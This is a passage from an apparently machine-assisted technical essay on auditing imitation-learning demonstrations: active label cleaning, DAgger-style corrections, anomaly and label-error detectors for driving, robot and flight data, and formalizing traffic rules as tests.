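| The light turns yellow | 50 / 0 / 50 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Thick fog | 45 / 30 / 25 | 45 / 30 / 25 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
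| A horse-drawn cart ahead | 95 / 5 / 0 | 25 / 75 / 0 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

Entropy selects the fog, margin selects the yellow light, and mutual information selects the cart. The cart is probably the best choice for training, since the networks may disagree about it simply because they have seen so few carts. One more label for the yellow light would teach them little, because good drivers sometimes stop and sometimes drive on.

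### An audit needs a different score

In a fourth moment, a child is crossing and both networks give 97% to braking, 2% to coasting and 1% to accelerating, but the recorded driver accelerated. None of the three formulas takes into account what the driver did. The entropy is 0.22 bits, the margin is 0.95 and the mutual information is zero, so all three rank this moment last.

*Clean or Annotate* (2021) points out that active learning starts with unlabeled examples and decides which ones to label. The method assumes that the labeler will then get them right. In behavior cloning, every record already has a label, the recorded action, and an auditor wants to know which of these labels are wrong.

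Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, use a score made for that question:

Φ = CE(label, p) − H(p)

CE is the cross-entropy, which for a record with a single label equals −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to that label. It is large when that probability is low. Subtracting the entropy lowers the priority of ambiguous cases, where a mismatch is weaker evidence of an error and reviewers take longer to agree. The driver who accelerated toward the child scores 6.64 − 0.22 = 6.42, while a driver who coasted in the fog scores 1.74 − 1.54 = 0.20.

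Bernhardt and colleagues tested the approach on 26,684 chest X-rays, about 12.7% of them mislabeled. In their simulation, reviewers looked at the highest-ranked images one at a time until a majority agreed on each label. Raising the share of correct labels to 90% took a third as many reviews as with images in random order. That is a large saving on a small improvement, since about 87% of the labels were right to begin with. (Subtracting the entropy made little difference on the X-rays, so this result came from the cross-entropy alone.)

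They also compared their score with mutual information on a set of photographs in which 30% of the labels were wrong. After the same number of reviews, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the corrected data rose from 64.1% to 68.4% with their score and to 68.3% with mutual information. But mutual information repaired far fewer labels, so a model's accuracy alone does not show how well a method has cleaned the data.

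The approach has been practical on data other than standard benchmark photographs. *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos* used an ensemble of models to find the 24,997 video frames whose labels least matched the models' predictions, and people then corrected the labels by hand.

Reviewers make mistakes too, so some of the labeling budget may be better used to recheck old labels. *ActiveLab* (2023) chooses at each step between labeling a new example and rechecking an old one. In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Forhad and Shi (2026) show that when the labeler was often wrong, ordinary active learning did worse than labeling random examples, because it had collected wrong labels for the examples that influence the model most. Their method therefore also rechecks old labels that look suspicious. On handwritten digits with 30% wrong labels, it eventually caught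 43% of the errors, compared with 16% for random rechecks. On small color photographs, it caught 21%, compared with 17%.

Forhad and Shi also simulated a labeler who confuses particular pairs of digits, such as 7 and 1. Accuracy reached 84.9% with their rechecks, 83.7% with ActiveLab and 70.1% without rechecking. Rechecking could help because the simulated labeler sometimes labeled the same 7 correctly. They assume in their theory that errors are independent across attempts, so a labeler who is wrong 30% of the time would give three wrong answers in a row only 2.7% of the time. Rechecking would not expose a mistaken belief, because someone who believes that rolling through a stop sign is correct will give the same answer every time.

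Errors that most people share can interfere with an audit before reviewers see any examples. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn consistent errors, which then stay hidden, and that random selection may work better if most of the labels are wrong. For example, a model trained on 199 rolling stops at stop signs for every full stop would give a full stop a probability of 0.5%. The full stop would then score 7.6 and each rolling stop slightly below zero, so the audit would send reviewers the only legal stop as a suspected error.

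### What selection has done for driving

Driving researchers have mostly used active learning to improve models, and their results are little evidence of how many bad demonstrations it finds. In NVIDIA's best-known test, eight networks selected 19,000 images from two million taken at night, experts chose another 19,000 by hand, and people labeled both sets. Bicycle detection improved by 5.94 points with the networks' selection and by 1.36 points with the experts'. The test images came from both selections, which may have favored the networks. On test images from the experts' selection alone, the gains were 3.18 and 2.28 points, respectively. The labelers only had to mark where the bicycles were, which a person can usually see, and nobody judged how the car had been driven.

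Lu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ActiveAD*, moved the idea to systems that plan a route directly from camera images. They worked with nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes. They started with 10% of the scenes, chosen for variety in weather, light, maneuvers and speed. In two further rounds they added 10% each, using three measures added together:

- how far the planned route was from the one the human driver took
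- how close the plan came to other road users
- how uncertain the model was about what nearby vehicles would do

A model trained on the selected 30% of scenes planned routes that led to collisions in 0.21% of cases, compared with 0.25% for a model trained on all scenes and 0.37% for one trained on a random 30%. Rates this low reflect few collisions, so the difference between 0.21% and 0.25% is weak evidence of an improvement. General-purpose active learning methods did no better than random selection, or only slightly better. When Lu and colleagues selected scenes in the later rounds using only the distance from the human route, the collision rate was 0.35%.

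Using that distance means assuming the human's route is correct. If a driver swerved dangerously, the model's plan would differ a lot from the driver's route, and the scene would be among the first sent to the labelers. They would draw accurate boxes around all the cars, but the demonstration would still be bad.

More recent work relies less on uncertainty. *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) selects scenes using a driving network's internal representations of them, and also came close to the performance of training on all of nuScenes with 30% of the data. *AXE* (2026), a technical report from a driving challenge, combines several methods, including a search for the kinds of scenes where the model fails, to select 1,400 clips from about 10,000.

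Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*. They started with a planner trained on 1,000 ten-second clips and let each method add 4,000 more from a pool of 31,539. The planner's score combines nine measures, such as avoiding collisions and staying in the drivable area.

| Selection method | Driving score |
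|---|---|
| No added clips | 72.0 |
| Highest entropy | 73.5 |
| Random | 80.4 |
| Most varied clips | 83.6 |
| Dimlioglu and colleagues' method | 84.3 |

Their method sorts the clips into groups, in this case by city, and measures in small trial runs how much each group improves the score. It fits a curve to the results for each group *i*:

gain_i(n) = a_i (1 − e^(−n/τ_i))

Here *n* is the number of clips added, a_i is the most that the group can contribute, and τ_i sets how quickly its benefit runs out. The next clip always comes from the group with the largest expected gain. The method directly measures whether data helps, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know than uncertainty is. But a low gain is ambiguous. Las Vegas contributed least and leveled off early, which could mean that its drivers were bad or that its clips resembled each other. And with groups as large as cities,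 a few terrible drivers in Boston would go unnoticed among the good ones.

### Questions nobody can answer

Dimlioglu and colleagues do not trace why the most uncertain clips were so much worse than random ones, but an older study of a different task found a cause that could apply. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tried eight active learning methods with five models on four sets of questions about photographs. The methods brought little or no improvement over random selection, and some did worse.

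To find out why, the researchers tracked how much probability a model gave to the correct answer during training. It stayed low throughout for 25–30% of the examples in the best-known dataset, and the methods kept choosing these examples first. The 100 such examples that the researchers examined from each of two datasets all belonged to a few recognizable groups. Some questions required reading text in the image or knowing what a symbol meant, which the models could not do. Others had no single answer, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. Labeling errors were rare, so a reviewer looking for wrong labels would have spent most of the time on correct ones. After the researchers removed the half of the pool that was hardest for the models to learn, active learning needed two to three times fewer examples than random selection.

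In driving data, the same problem arises when the recording leaves out the reason for an action, such as a siren that made the driver slow down. The model cannot predict the action, so the clip looks highly uncertain and goes to a reviewer who cannot judge it either.

Karamcheti and colleagues suggested training a classifier to recognize unlearnable examples and set them aside. The entropy term in Bernhardt and colleagues' score does something similar by lowering the priority of cases on which a model is unsure. *When and What to Teach* (2026) describes a system for software agents that use websites. When an agent fails, the system estimates from past outcomes whether the teacher could solve that kind of failure, and requests a demonstration only if it probably could. These methods save labor, but an audit should count the skipped cases as unresolved. If they go back into the training set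 without a note, they will look the same as records that a person has checked.

Long recordings are also difficult to rank because one score has to summarize many moments. *FailureSpot* (2026) selects robot recordings by their average entropy, and people then mark when each failure happened. Averaging can hide a short mistake. If 10 steps in a 500-step recording have 1 bit of entropy each and the rest have none, the average is 0.02 bits, and the recording would rank below one that is mildly uncertain throughout. Using the maximum entropy instead avoids this, but a single glitch can then put a recording at the top.

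### Asking for help during a run

All these methods choose from recorded situations, but a trained policy soon reaches situations outside the recordings. If a driving policy drifts toward the curb, the dataset may contain no demonstration of what to do there, because the recorded drivers stayed in their lane. The policy's next mistake then takes it further from the situations in the dataset.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed this with DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The policy acts, an expert says what the right action would have been in each situation it reached, and these answers join the training data for the next version. In early rounds the expert can share control. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the mixture as

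π_t = β_t π* + (1 − β_t) π̂_t

where π* is the expert, π̂_t is the current policy and β_t is the expert's share in round *t*. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

DAgger can expose a bad habit that the policy learned from its data. If the policy rolls through a stop sign and the expert answers "stop", that answer contradicts the old recordings. But DAgger trains on everything collected so far, so the recordings that caused the habit stay in the dataset, and an auditor has to use the contradiction to find them. More rounds of DAgger only bring the policy closer to the expert, including the expert's mistakes.

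Answering for every situation is a lot of work, so later versions ask less often. SafeDAgger trains a separate predictor of when the policy will be unsafe, and EnsembleDAgger uses the uncertainty of several models (both summarized in *TubeDAgger*, 2025). *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) sets a fixed limit on interventions and requests help when a situation is unfamiliar or risky. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) extends the problem to many robots that share a smaller number of human supervisors. *RECALL* (2026) collects recovery demonstrations, starting from the states where a robot's policy was most uncertain.

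Active learning systems that query when a policy is uncertain or a situation is unfamiliar are unlikely to query when the policy is confident but wrong. For example, a policy trained on 199 rolling stops and one full stop has an entropy of only 0.05 bits at the stop line, and the situation is common in its training data.

The alternative is to let people decide when to step in, as HG-DAgger does. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when people do this. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps in total. A trained model estimated how promising each state was. Participants tended to take over after progress had stalled for a while, though the robot's individual actions were about as good at those moments as at others.

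This pattern is a problem for an audit that relies on takeovers, because supervisors would have little reason to intervene when an error doesn't slow progress. A car that rolls through a stop sign or follows too closely makes excellent progress, and a software agent that clicks through security warnings finishes its task faster.

The corrections were worse than the demonstrations that people gave from the start. Some may only have looked worse, because a person might grasp an object from the left where the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore give the robot a small reward for trying a correction, but whether it keeps the correction depends on the outcome of the task. This raised success rates by 10–50% over competing methods. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, takes the similar view that, across this family of methods, adding corrections to the data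 helps only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

Some recent systems need fewer human answers. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that started with expert supervision and then improved from records of whether each task had succeeded, with no further actions from experts. The expert's bad habits therefore stop adding new errors, but the success records become the new labels, and a failure recorded as a success would reward the wrong behavior.

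### Can stronger labelers stand in?

If reviewers make mistakes, one option is to use a more reliable reviewer, such as a program like Motional's cloud system, which has more information about the scene than the car had at the time.

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a driving model learns from such a teacher. In the driving simulator CARLA, researchers usually train a camera-based student to copy an expert program that knows the exact position and speed of every road user, including those the student cannot see. *LEAD* reduced this advantage by making the expert ignore pedestrians outside the camera's view, slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room when turning across oncoming traffic. The expert drove as well as before, but the student's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on long routes and only from 83.6 to 84.9 on short ones.

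When an expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the student gets a recording of a car braking for no visible reason. An auditor with hindsight can likewise mark a driver as careless for not braking for a pedestrian that the driver couldn't see. Whether the driver acted well depends on what was visible at the time, and a corrected action should be one that the policy could have chosen from its own cameras.

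Panels of experts do better on questions that their training prepares them for. For example, the X-rays in Bernhardt and colleagues' study were first labeled by software, which extracted the labels from medical reports. When radiologists later reviewed the images, they found no signs of pneumonia in 441 of the 808 that the software had labeled as pneumonia.

A panel also averages out individual mistakes. If nine reviewers are each wrong 30% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong in about 10% of cases. Averaging does not correct a habit that all nine share, such as the rolling stop. Traffic-safety specialists might judge a rolling stop better than ordinary drivers would, but only if they are shown a clip of one. A score based on what most drivers do will not select such clips, so some of the panel's cases have to come from a random sample.

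## What do automated anomaly detectors catch and miss?

Most of a fleet's recordings will never reach a person, but anomaly detection can look for bad records without a reviewer by scoring how far each one departs from the rest of the data. It works well on shaky movement and on labels that clash with the behavior they describe. It does much worse on mistakes made smoothly, and it tends to flag rare maneuvers whether or not they were right. Random samples would show a panel of experts some clips that no score selects.

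### Scoring a recording

Recordings differ in length, so software usually reduces each one to a fixed list of numbers, called features, before comparing them. For a car trip these might be the average speed, the hardest braking and the amount of steering.

An isolation forest looks for records that are easy to separate from the others. *RIFT* (2026) describes the standard procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of the records.
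2. Choose a feature at random, such as the hardest braking, and a random value between the lowest and the highest in the sample.
3. Put the records below that value in one group and the rest in another.
4. Split each group again in the same way until every record is alone.
5. Build many such trees from different samples, and average the number of splits it took to isolate each record.

A trip with one extremely hard stop will often be alone after a few splits, while an ordinary trip stays in a crowd for longer. *Anomaly Detection in Beehives* (2021) gives the usual formula for the score:

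s = 2^(−E(h) / c)

E(h) is the average number of splits for the record, and c is the average expected for the sample size. A score near 1 indicates an anomaly, and a score of 0.5 or less indicates a normal record. With samples of 256 records, c is about 10.2, so a trip that takes 4 splits to isolate scores 0.76 and one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

A simpler outlier score is a record's average distance to its *k* nearest neighbors, the records most similar to it. A trip that resembles at least a few others gets a low score, even if it is far from the dataset's average.

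Motion-quality scores rate the movement itself. Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, explains the common ones. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so abrupt starts and stops raise it. Spectral arc length breaks speed over time into its frequencies and measures the length of the resulting curve, which is short for one deliberate reach and longer when there are many small hesitations. Rehabilitation researchers developed it to compare patients' reaching movements with healthy people's. Roboticists use it on the theory that skilled operators move in a few committed strokes.

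### A test with known mistakes

Testing what such scores catch requires knowing which records are bad, so *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) added the faults deliberately. It used a simple simulation in which a robot arm picks up an object and carries it to a target. A scripted controller produced good demonstrations, and 40% of them were then corrupted in one of two ways. Some were given subtle faults, such as shaky actions, a tremor or an early end. In others, the gripper opened while the arm was carrying the object, so the arm dropped it and finished the movement empty.

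Bedi then ranked the demonstrations with seven scores, none of which used the fault labels. He measured each ranking by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random bad record as more suspicious than a random good one (guessing gives 0.5). He also trained policies by behavior cloning on the demonstrations that each score rated best, and counted how often the policies completed the task.

| Score | AUROC, subtle faults | AUROC, early release | Policy success, subtle faults | Policy success, early release |
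|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 0.54 | 71.3% | 35.3% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.87 | 0.86 | not reported | 48.0% |
| Similarity to the typical path | 0.53 | 0.76 | not reported | 37.3% |
| Length | 0.63 | 0.50 | 56.7% | 38.7% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 70.0% | 27.3% |
| Variation in the actions | 0.00 | 0.47 | 41.3% | 30.7% |
| Combination of action features | 0.00 | 0.29 | 56.0% | 32.0% |
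| *No curation* | | | 55.3% | 36.0% |
| *Good demonstrations only* | | | 72.0% | 62.7% |

The isolation forest was nearly perfect at detecting subtle faults but close to chance at detecting dropped objects. It used only the actions, and an arm that has dropped its load moves much like one that still holds it. The nearest-neighbor score also used the situations the arm passed through, and it found most of the drops. A detector applied to recordings of office work has the same weakness as the isolation forest if its features describe only mouse movement and timing, because a click on "Delete" is as quick and steady as a click on "Archive".

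Smoothness had an AUROC of 0.24, which is worse than guessing. A company that used it to clean this dataset would have thrown out mostly good demonstrations. Reversing the score would make it fairly useful, with an AUROC of 0.76, but the company would need trusted labels to discover that.

Only the nearest-neighbor score clearly improved the policy after early releases, raising success from 36.0% to 48.0%. That closes 45% of the gap to a policy trained only on good demonstrations, though Bedi puts it at about a third. Similarity to the typical path detected the fault almost as well but hardly improved the policy. A filter's effect on the policy also depends on which good demonstrations it discards along with the bad ones, which AUROC doesn't measure.

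These results come from one toy task with faults that Bedi injected, and he chose the early release partly because it would be hard to see in the actions. He trained each policy only three times, and the policy results are noisy enough that smoothness, which could not detect subtle faults at all, still seemed to raise success from 55.3% to 70.0%. The detection results varied much less between repetitions.

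Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, repeated the early-release test in a more realistic simulator and found a problem that could affect any such benchmark. Faulty demonstrations ran to the 500-step time limit, while good ones ended after about 325 steps, so five scores separated them perfectly just by measuring length. After Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, the isolation forest's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.44. The arm hardly used its gripper after the drop, so the faulty recordings looked less unusual than the good ones.

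In this second test, the score with the best AUROC (0.80) led to a policy that succeeded 13.3% of the time, while a score with an AUROC of 0.64 led to one that succeeded 90.0% of the time. This is an odd result to build on. Of the 80 demonstrations, 64 were faulty, and each score kept 60, so even a perfect ranking would have reduced the faulty share only from 80% to 73%. Bedi does not explain how such a small change could raise success from 3.3% to 90%. He also fitted several scores to clean demonstrations, which an auditor would not have.

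Scoring each part of a task separately does not necessarily help detect a brief mistake. Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, divided the task into four phases, ranked the demonstrations within each and averaged the ranks. Only one phase contained the fault, so three quarters of the average came from phases without it. On two of three tasks, this method did worse than both simpler methods he compared it with.

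### What motion scores measure

Simple motion scores have also produced good results with real people's demonstrations. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, convert the path of a robot's gripper into frequencies and add up the power:

W = Σ_Ω Σ_d |X_d(Ω)|²

X_d(Ω) is the strength of frequency Ω in direction *d*. The method discards the recordings with the highest W, on the theory that hesitant, jerky operators add high frequencies. Scoring a dataset takes ten seconds, compared with five or six hours for two methods that use trained models.

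The method was tested on two simulated tasks, with 300 demonstrations each from 15 non-expert users. When policies worked from exact positions, discarding half of the demonstrations raised success from 31% to 86% on one task and from 44% to 79% on the other. In a separate study, five older adults at a retirement facility gave 92 demonstrations of opening a microwave with a robot arm, and researchers fine-tuned a general-purpose robot model on each person's recordings. Success averaged 15% with all the recordings and 38% after the worst-scoring 40% were removed. It rose for all five participants, though each result comes from only 20 attempts.

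It is less clear that W measures smoothness. By a standard identity, Parseval's theorem, the total power over all frequencies depends only on the number of time steps T and the squared positions:

Σ_Ω |X_d(Ω)|² = T · Σ_t x_d(t)²

Shuffling the time steps would make a movement very jerky but leave W unchanged, while listing every position twice would quadruple W. Unless the software applies a correction missing from the published formula, W therefore mostly reflects the recording's length and the gripper's distance from the coordinate origin.

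Length can be a good guide to skill, which may be why the method works. Bassi examined one of the datasets that Sojib and colleagues also used, in which six people of known skill move a can. Length alone separated the better operators from the worse ones with an AUROC of 0.957, and spectral arc length did so with 0.952. Among recordings of similar length, spectral arc length fell to 0.628, while plain jerk rose from 0.584 to 0.896. (Only seven recordings by the worse operators remained in that comparison, but a second task showed the same pattern.)

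Skill also differs from success. Bassi used another set of 3,900 machine-generated attempts, all 150 steps long, of which 18.4% succeeded. Spectral arc length was no better than guessing at separating successes from failures. A second published score, which measures how far a path strays from a smoothed copy of itself, had an AUROC of 0.376, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Successful arms made a large, committed movement down to the can. In the failed attempt Bassi details, the arm hovered while its gripper opened and closed, and a smoothed copy could follow that path closely.

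A behavior-cloning policy trained on the half that ranked better on this score succeeded 24.0% of the time, compared with 36.0% for a random half and 89.2% for the successful attempts alone. Filtering by jerk made no clear difference to the same kind of policy, but it raised a diffusion policy's success rate from 12.0% to 21.2%. A filter that helps one policy may therefore not help another trained on the same data.

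A driver who glides through a red light would get a better smoothness score than one who brakes hard for a child. The score can still help filter out clumsy control, as long as nobody treats a good score as evidence that the driver did the right thing.

### Labels that clash with the behavior

Another family of detectors checks whether a label fits the record it belongs to. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use a model's predictions for records that it did not train on. For each possible label *j*, the method first computes a threshold:

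t_j = the average probability that the model gives to *j*, over all records labeled *j*

It then assigns label *j* to a record if the model's probability for *j* reaches the threshold t_j. If several labels reach their thresholds, it assigns the most probable of them. The method flags the record if the assigned label differs from the recorded one.

In this invented example, a model predicts which button an office worker pressed:

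| Recording | Recorded click | Probability of "Archive" | Probability of "Delete" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Archive | 95% | 5% | Archive |
| 2 | Archive | 90% | 10% | Archive |
| 3 | Archive | 70% | 30% | No decision |
| 4 | Delete | 25% | 75% | Delete |
| 5 | Delete | 55% | 45% | Delete |
| 6 | Delete | 90% | 10% | Archive, so flagged |

The threshold for "Archive" is (95 + 90 + 70) / 3 = 85%, and for "Delete" it is (75 + 45 + 10) / 3 = 43%. For recording 5, the model gives "Archive" 55% and "Delete" 45%. Only the "Delete" probability exceeds its threshold, so the method does not flag the recording. The thresholds correct for a model that is generally more confident about one label than another.

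The theory behind the method assumes that mistakes depend only on the correct label, not the situation. For example, workers would have to press "Delete" instead of "Archive" equally often for every kind of message. This assumption probably doesn't hold for demonstrators, since people make more mistakes when they are tired, hurried or unable to see well.

To measure how often flags are right, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten well-known datasets of images, text and sound, and showed flagged examples to five online workers each. On average, 51% of the flags were real errors, but the share ranged from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for a collection of sounds. One false alarm was a correctly labeled photo of an airplane, taken from inside the cockpit, that looked unlike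 the other airplane photos. The workers saw only flagged examples, so the study doesn't show how many errors the method missed.

Tests on artificial errors may make detectors look better than they are. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested several methods on real errors in the boxes that people had drawn around objects, and all of them did worse than in earlier tests on artificial errors. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) tested both kinds of error. The design that did best in most cases averages a model's predictions for its own training data and compares the score of the recorded label with that of the best alternative. However, each method in that test flagged exactly as many records as there were errors, a number that an auditor does not know.

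### The right movement with the wrong instruction

Label checks are most useful when the recorded behavior is fine but its description is wrong. In *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) built a detector for such errors in robot recordings, such as an arm picking up a bottle when the instruction reads "place bottle in box".

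The detector treats each camera as a separate expert, and does the same with the record of the robot's own joints and movements. For each expert, a network turns the recording into a list of numbers so that similar behavior gets similar numbers. The detector then scores each task by how many of the 30 nearest recordings have that task's label, counting closer recordings more. It also measures the distance to the average recording of each task, and combines the two results into a probability p_m(y) that expert *m* gives to task *y*.

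An expert that cannot tell the tasks apart should count for little. Its weight is

r_m = 1 − H(p_m) / log C

where H is the entropy and C is the number of tasks. The experts' probabilities are then multiplied together, each raised to the power of its weight:

p(y) ∝ Π_m p_m(y)^(r_m)

Suppose the two possible tasks are "pick up" and "place", and something blocks the head camera. The prediction from that camera is 50% for each task, so its weight is zero. The wrist camera gives 90% to "pick up" and gets a weight of 0.53, and the joint data give it 80% and get a weight of 0.28. The product comes to 83% for "pick up". If the recorded instruction is "place", the method flags the recording and suggests "pick up" instead.

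Holk and colleagues swapped 30% of the instructions in four sets of simulated tasks. Their detector's AUROC was at least 0.99 in every test, compared with 0.75 to 0.99 for confident learning, and every replacement instruction suggested for a correctly flagged record was right. Part of this success comes from the test, because they chose which instructions to swap using the same numerical descriptions of the videos that the detector used, and the simulated tasks were easy to tell apart.

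The results on real robots are therefore more informative. For these tests, the researchers randomly swapped 30% of the instructions in two datasets totaling 4,240 recordings. In the larger dataset, the method found 99.2% of the swapped instructions, and almost everything it flagged was faulty. It did much worse on recordings in which the operator had neglected the head camera, finding 30% of them at the standard setting and 78% at a more sensitive one.

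The researchers then compared removing the flagged recordings with giving them the suggested instructions, in one of the real-robot settings:

| Training data | Success over all stages | Success at placing the object |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 73.8% | 50% |
| Flagged recordings removed | 78.8% | 40% |
| Flagged recordings relabeled | 90.0% | 65% |

Removing recordings also removed examples of how to put an object down, which the robot needed regardless of the instruction, while relabeling kept those examples. Each figure for placing comes from 20 attempts, so the drop from 50% to 40% is a difference of two attempts.

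Relabeling helps only if the new labels are correct. In the other setting, Holk and colleagues' method suggested the correct instruction for 97.9% of the errors it found, and relabeling raised success from 62.5% to 77.5%. Confident learning suggested the correct instruction for 67.2%, and success was 60.0% after relabeling with its suggestions.

In simulation, filtering helped only where the policy needed the instruction to identify the task. It raised success from 58.7% to 77.5% on tasks that shared a scene but had different goals. On another set, where the scene usually revealed the task, success went from 86.2% to 83.2%, so the usual test showed no benefit. When the instruction named a different object from the one the scene suggested, the policy trained on filtered data grasped the requested object in 41.4% of runs, compared with 28.3% without filtering, and grasped the wrong but familiar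 object much less often.

The method needs a fixed list of tasks, and most of a recording's nearest neighbors must have the right label. If 20 of the 30 nearest recordings have the same wrong instruction, the vote will favor it. The method checks only whether the instruction matches the movement, so it can find an instruction that doesn't match a dropped bottle but can't determine whether dropping it was a mistake.

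Software agents' records are harder to compare, because two correct ways of doing a job may have few steps in common. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports that standard anomaly detectors reached an F1 score of at most 0.69 on agents' plans. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors found. Flagging every plan scores 0.67 on a balanced test set, where half the plans are bad. If the 0.69 comes from such a set, even the best detector barely improved on flagging everything. A model trained specifically to match plans to tasks reached 0.88 to 0.94 on balanced sets.

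*TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose language models also struggled to recognize faulty agent runs, and were even worse at locating the step that went wrong. A specialized model did better on both tasks. *TrajAD* created the faulty examples by altering correct runs, so the doubt about artificial errors in image labeling applies here too.

### Common mistakes and rare maneuvers

Outlier scores have two weaknesses that better features would not remove. They miss mistakes that most drivers make, such as following too closely, because common behavior is not an outlier. They can also flag a maneuver that the driver performed correctly, because the situation itself was rare.

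Suppose a company has a million clips and deletes the 1% with the highest outlier scores. The rates in this example are invented:

| Kind of clip | Clips | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct emergency maneuvers | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 100 |
| Unusual driver errors | 5,000 | 3,000 (60%) | 2,000 |
| Common bad habits | 100,000 | 500 (0.5%) | 99,500 |
| Ordinary good driving | 894,000 | 5,600 (0.6%) | 888,400 |
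| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 (1%) | 990,000 |

The filter removes most of the unusual errors, but the overall share of bad clips falls only from 10.5% to 10.3%. It also removes nine out of ten of the company's examples of how to avoid a crash. A test on ordinary roads might not reveal this loss, because the policy would rarely need to avoid a crash there.

The problem arises because an outlier score for the whole clip mixes two kinds of rarity. If *s* is the situation and *a* the action, then

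−log₂ P(s, a) = −log₂ P(s) − log₂ P(a | s)

Suppose a child runs into the road in one clip out of 100,000, and 97% of drivers brake when this happens. Braking for the child scores 16.61 + 0.04 = 16.65. Suppose also that a tenth of the clips show an empty road, where one driver in 1,000 swerves for no reason. That swerve scores 3.32 + 9.97 = 13.29, so a detector would rank the correct emergency stop as more suspicious than the needless swerve.

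Scoring clips with only the second term, the cross-entropy from Bernhardt and colleagues' score, solves this example, because the stop then scores 0.04 and the swerve 9.97. But a model has few examples of what drivers do when a child runs into the road, so its estimate is least reliable for the clips that most need protecting. The cross-entropy term also does nothing about common habits. A company can at least avoid the worst outcome by sending flagged clips to a reviewer instead of deleting them.

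### Flight recorders

Airlines routinely check flight recordings against limits that safety specialists set in advance, such as a maximum speed at 500 feet. Researchers have compared those limits with learned anomaly detectors.

*A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Machine Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested detectors on 674 landings by one aircraft in Detroit. Aviation experts confirmed 25 of the landings as anomalous. Fixed rules found 22 with no false alarms. A detector based on the local outlier factor, which compares how densely records cluster around a given record and around its neighbors, found all 25 with one false alarm. A clustering method found 21 with 34 false alarms.

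The perfect score is partly a result of how the test was designed. The experts considered only the 115 flights that the local outlier factor had given a raised score. They examined 46 of these and presumed the other 69 were normal. The test therefore could not count a dangerous landing as a miss if this detector had scored it as ordinary.

*Comparison of Algorithms for Anomaly Detection in Flight Recorder Data*, by Das, Li and colleagues, tested two learned detectors on 25,519 landings at a European airport. Of these flights, 729 had the most severe kind of deviation under the airline's limits. When each detector flagged roughly the most unusual 10% of flights, one caught 220 of the 729 and the other caught 86. A random selection of the same size would have caught about 71. At their strictest setting, the detectors flagged 277 and 203 flights, with only 33 in common.

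Both detectors flagged many landings simply because they used a less common procedure. At the 10% setting, one flagged 47% of visual landings but only 4% of those that used the standard instrument landing system. It also flagged 18% of automatic landings, which crews mostly use in poor visibility. Some of these flights may have had real problems, but a visual or automatic landing is not an error in itself.

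Expert review showed that the detectors could add to what the fixed limits caught. Both detectors flagged an approach that was much too fast, in which the crew may have misjudged the aircraft's energy, while the fixed limits recorded only minor deviations. In another case, a detector flagged an automatic landing in fog with only one autopilot engaged, although procedures required two. But the fixed limits caught a landing with a risk of striking the tail on the runway, which both detectors missed because their data did not include how quickly the nose was rising.

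Das and colleagues also describe a common mistake that learned detectors might have difficulty finding. Some pilots hold the nose up too long after the main wheels touch down, which risks a hard landing on the nosewheel. Enough pilots do this that the recordings look normal. A fixed limit on the time between main-wheel and nosewheel touchdown could catch it, if someone has recognized the problem and set that limit.

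## Can rules and learned critics judge behavior in place of people?

Like the limit on nosewheel timing, a rule that requires a full stop at stop signs can catch a habit that most people share, because it checks each recording separately. If 199 of 200 drivers roll over the line, it flags all 199.

Rules and learned critics still need a standard for judging behavior. Engineers write that standard directly into a rule. A critic, which is a model trained to judge the quality or safety of behavior, learns its standard from earlier judgments. If those judgments came from people who see nothing wrong with a rolling stop, the critic will probably accept it too.

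### Turning a traffic law into a test

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, turned parts of the German traffic code into tests that a computer can run on recordings. They split each law into a premise (when the law applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must then do). Exceptions in the law become extra conditions in the premise. The result always has the same form:

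G(premise ⇒ conclusion)

G comes from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and means "at every moment of the recording". Another operator, O[0,3], means "at some moment in the last three seconds". A test for a full stop could look like this:

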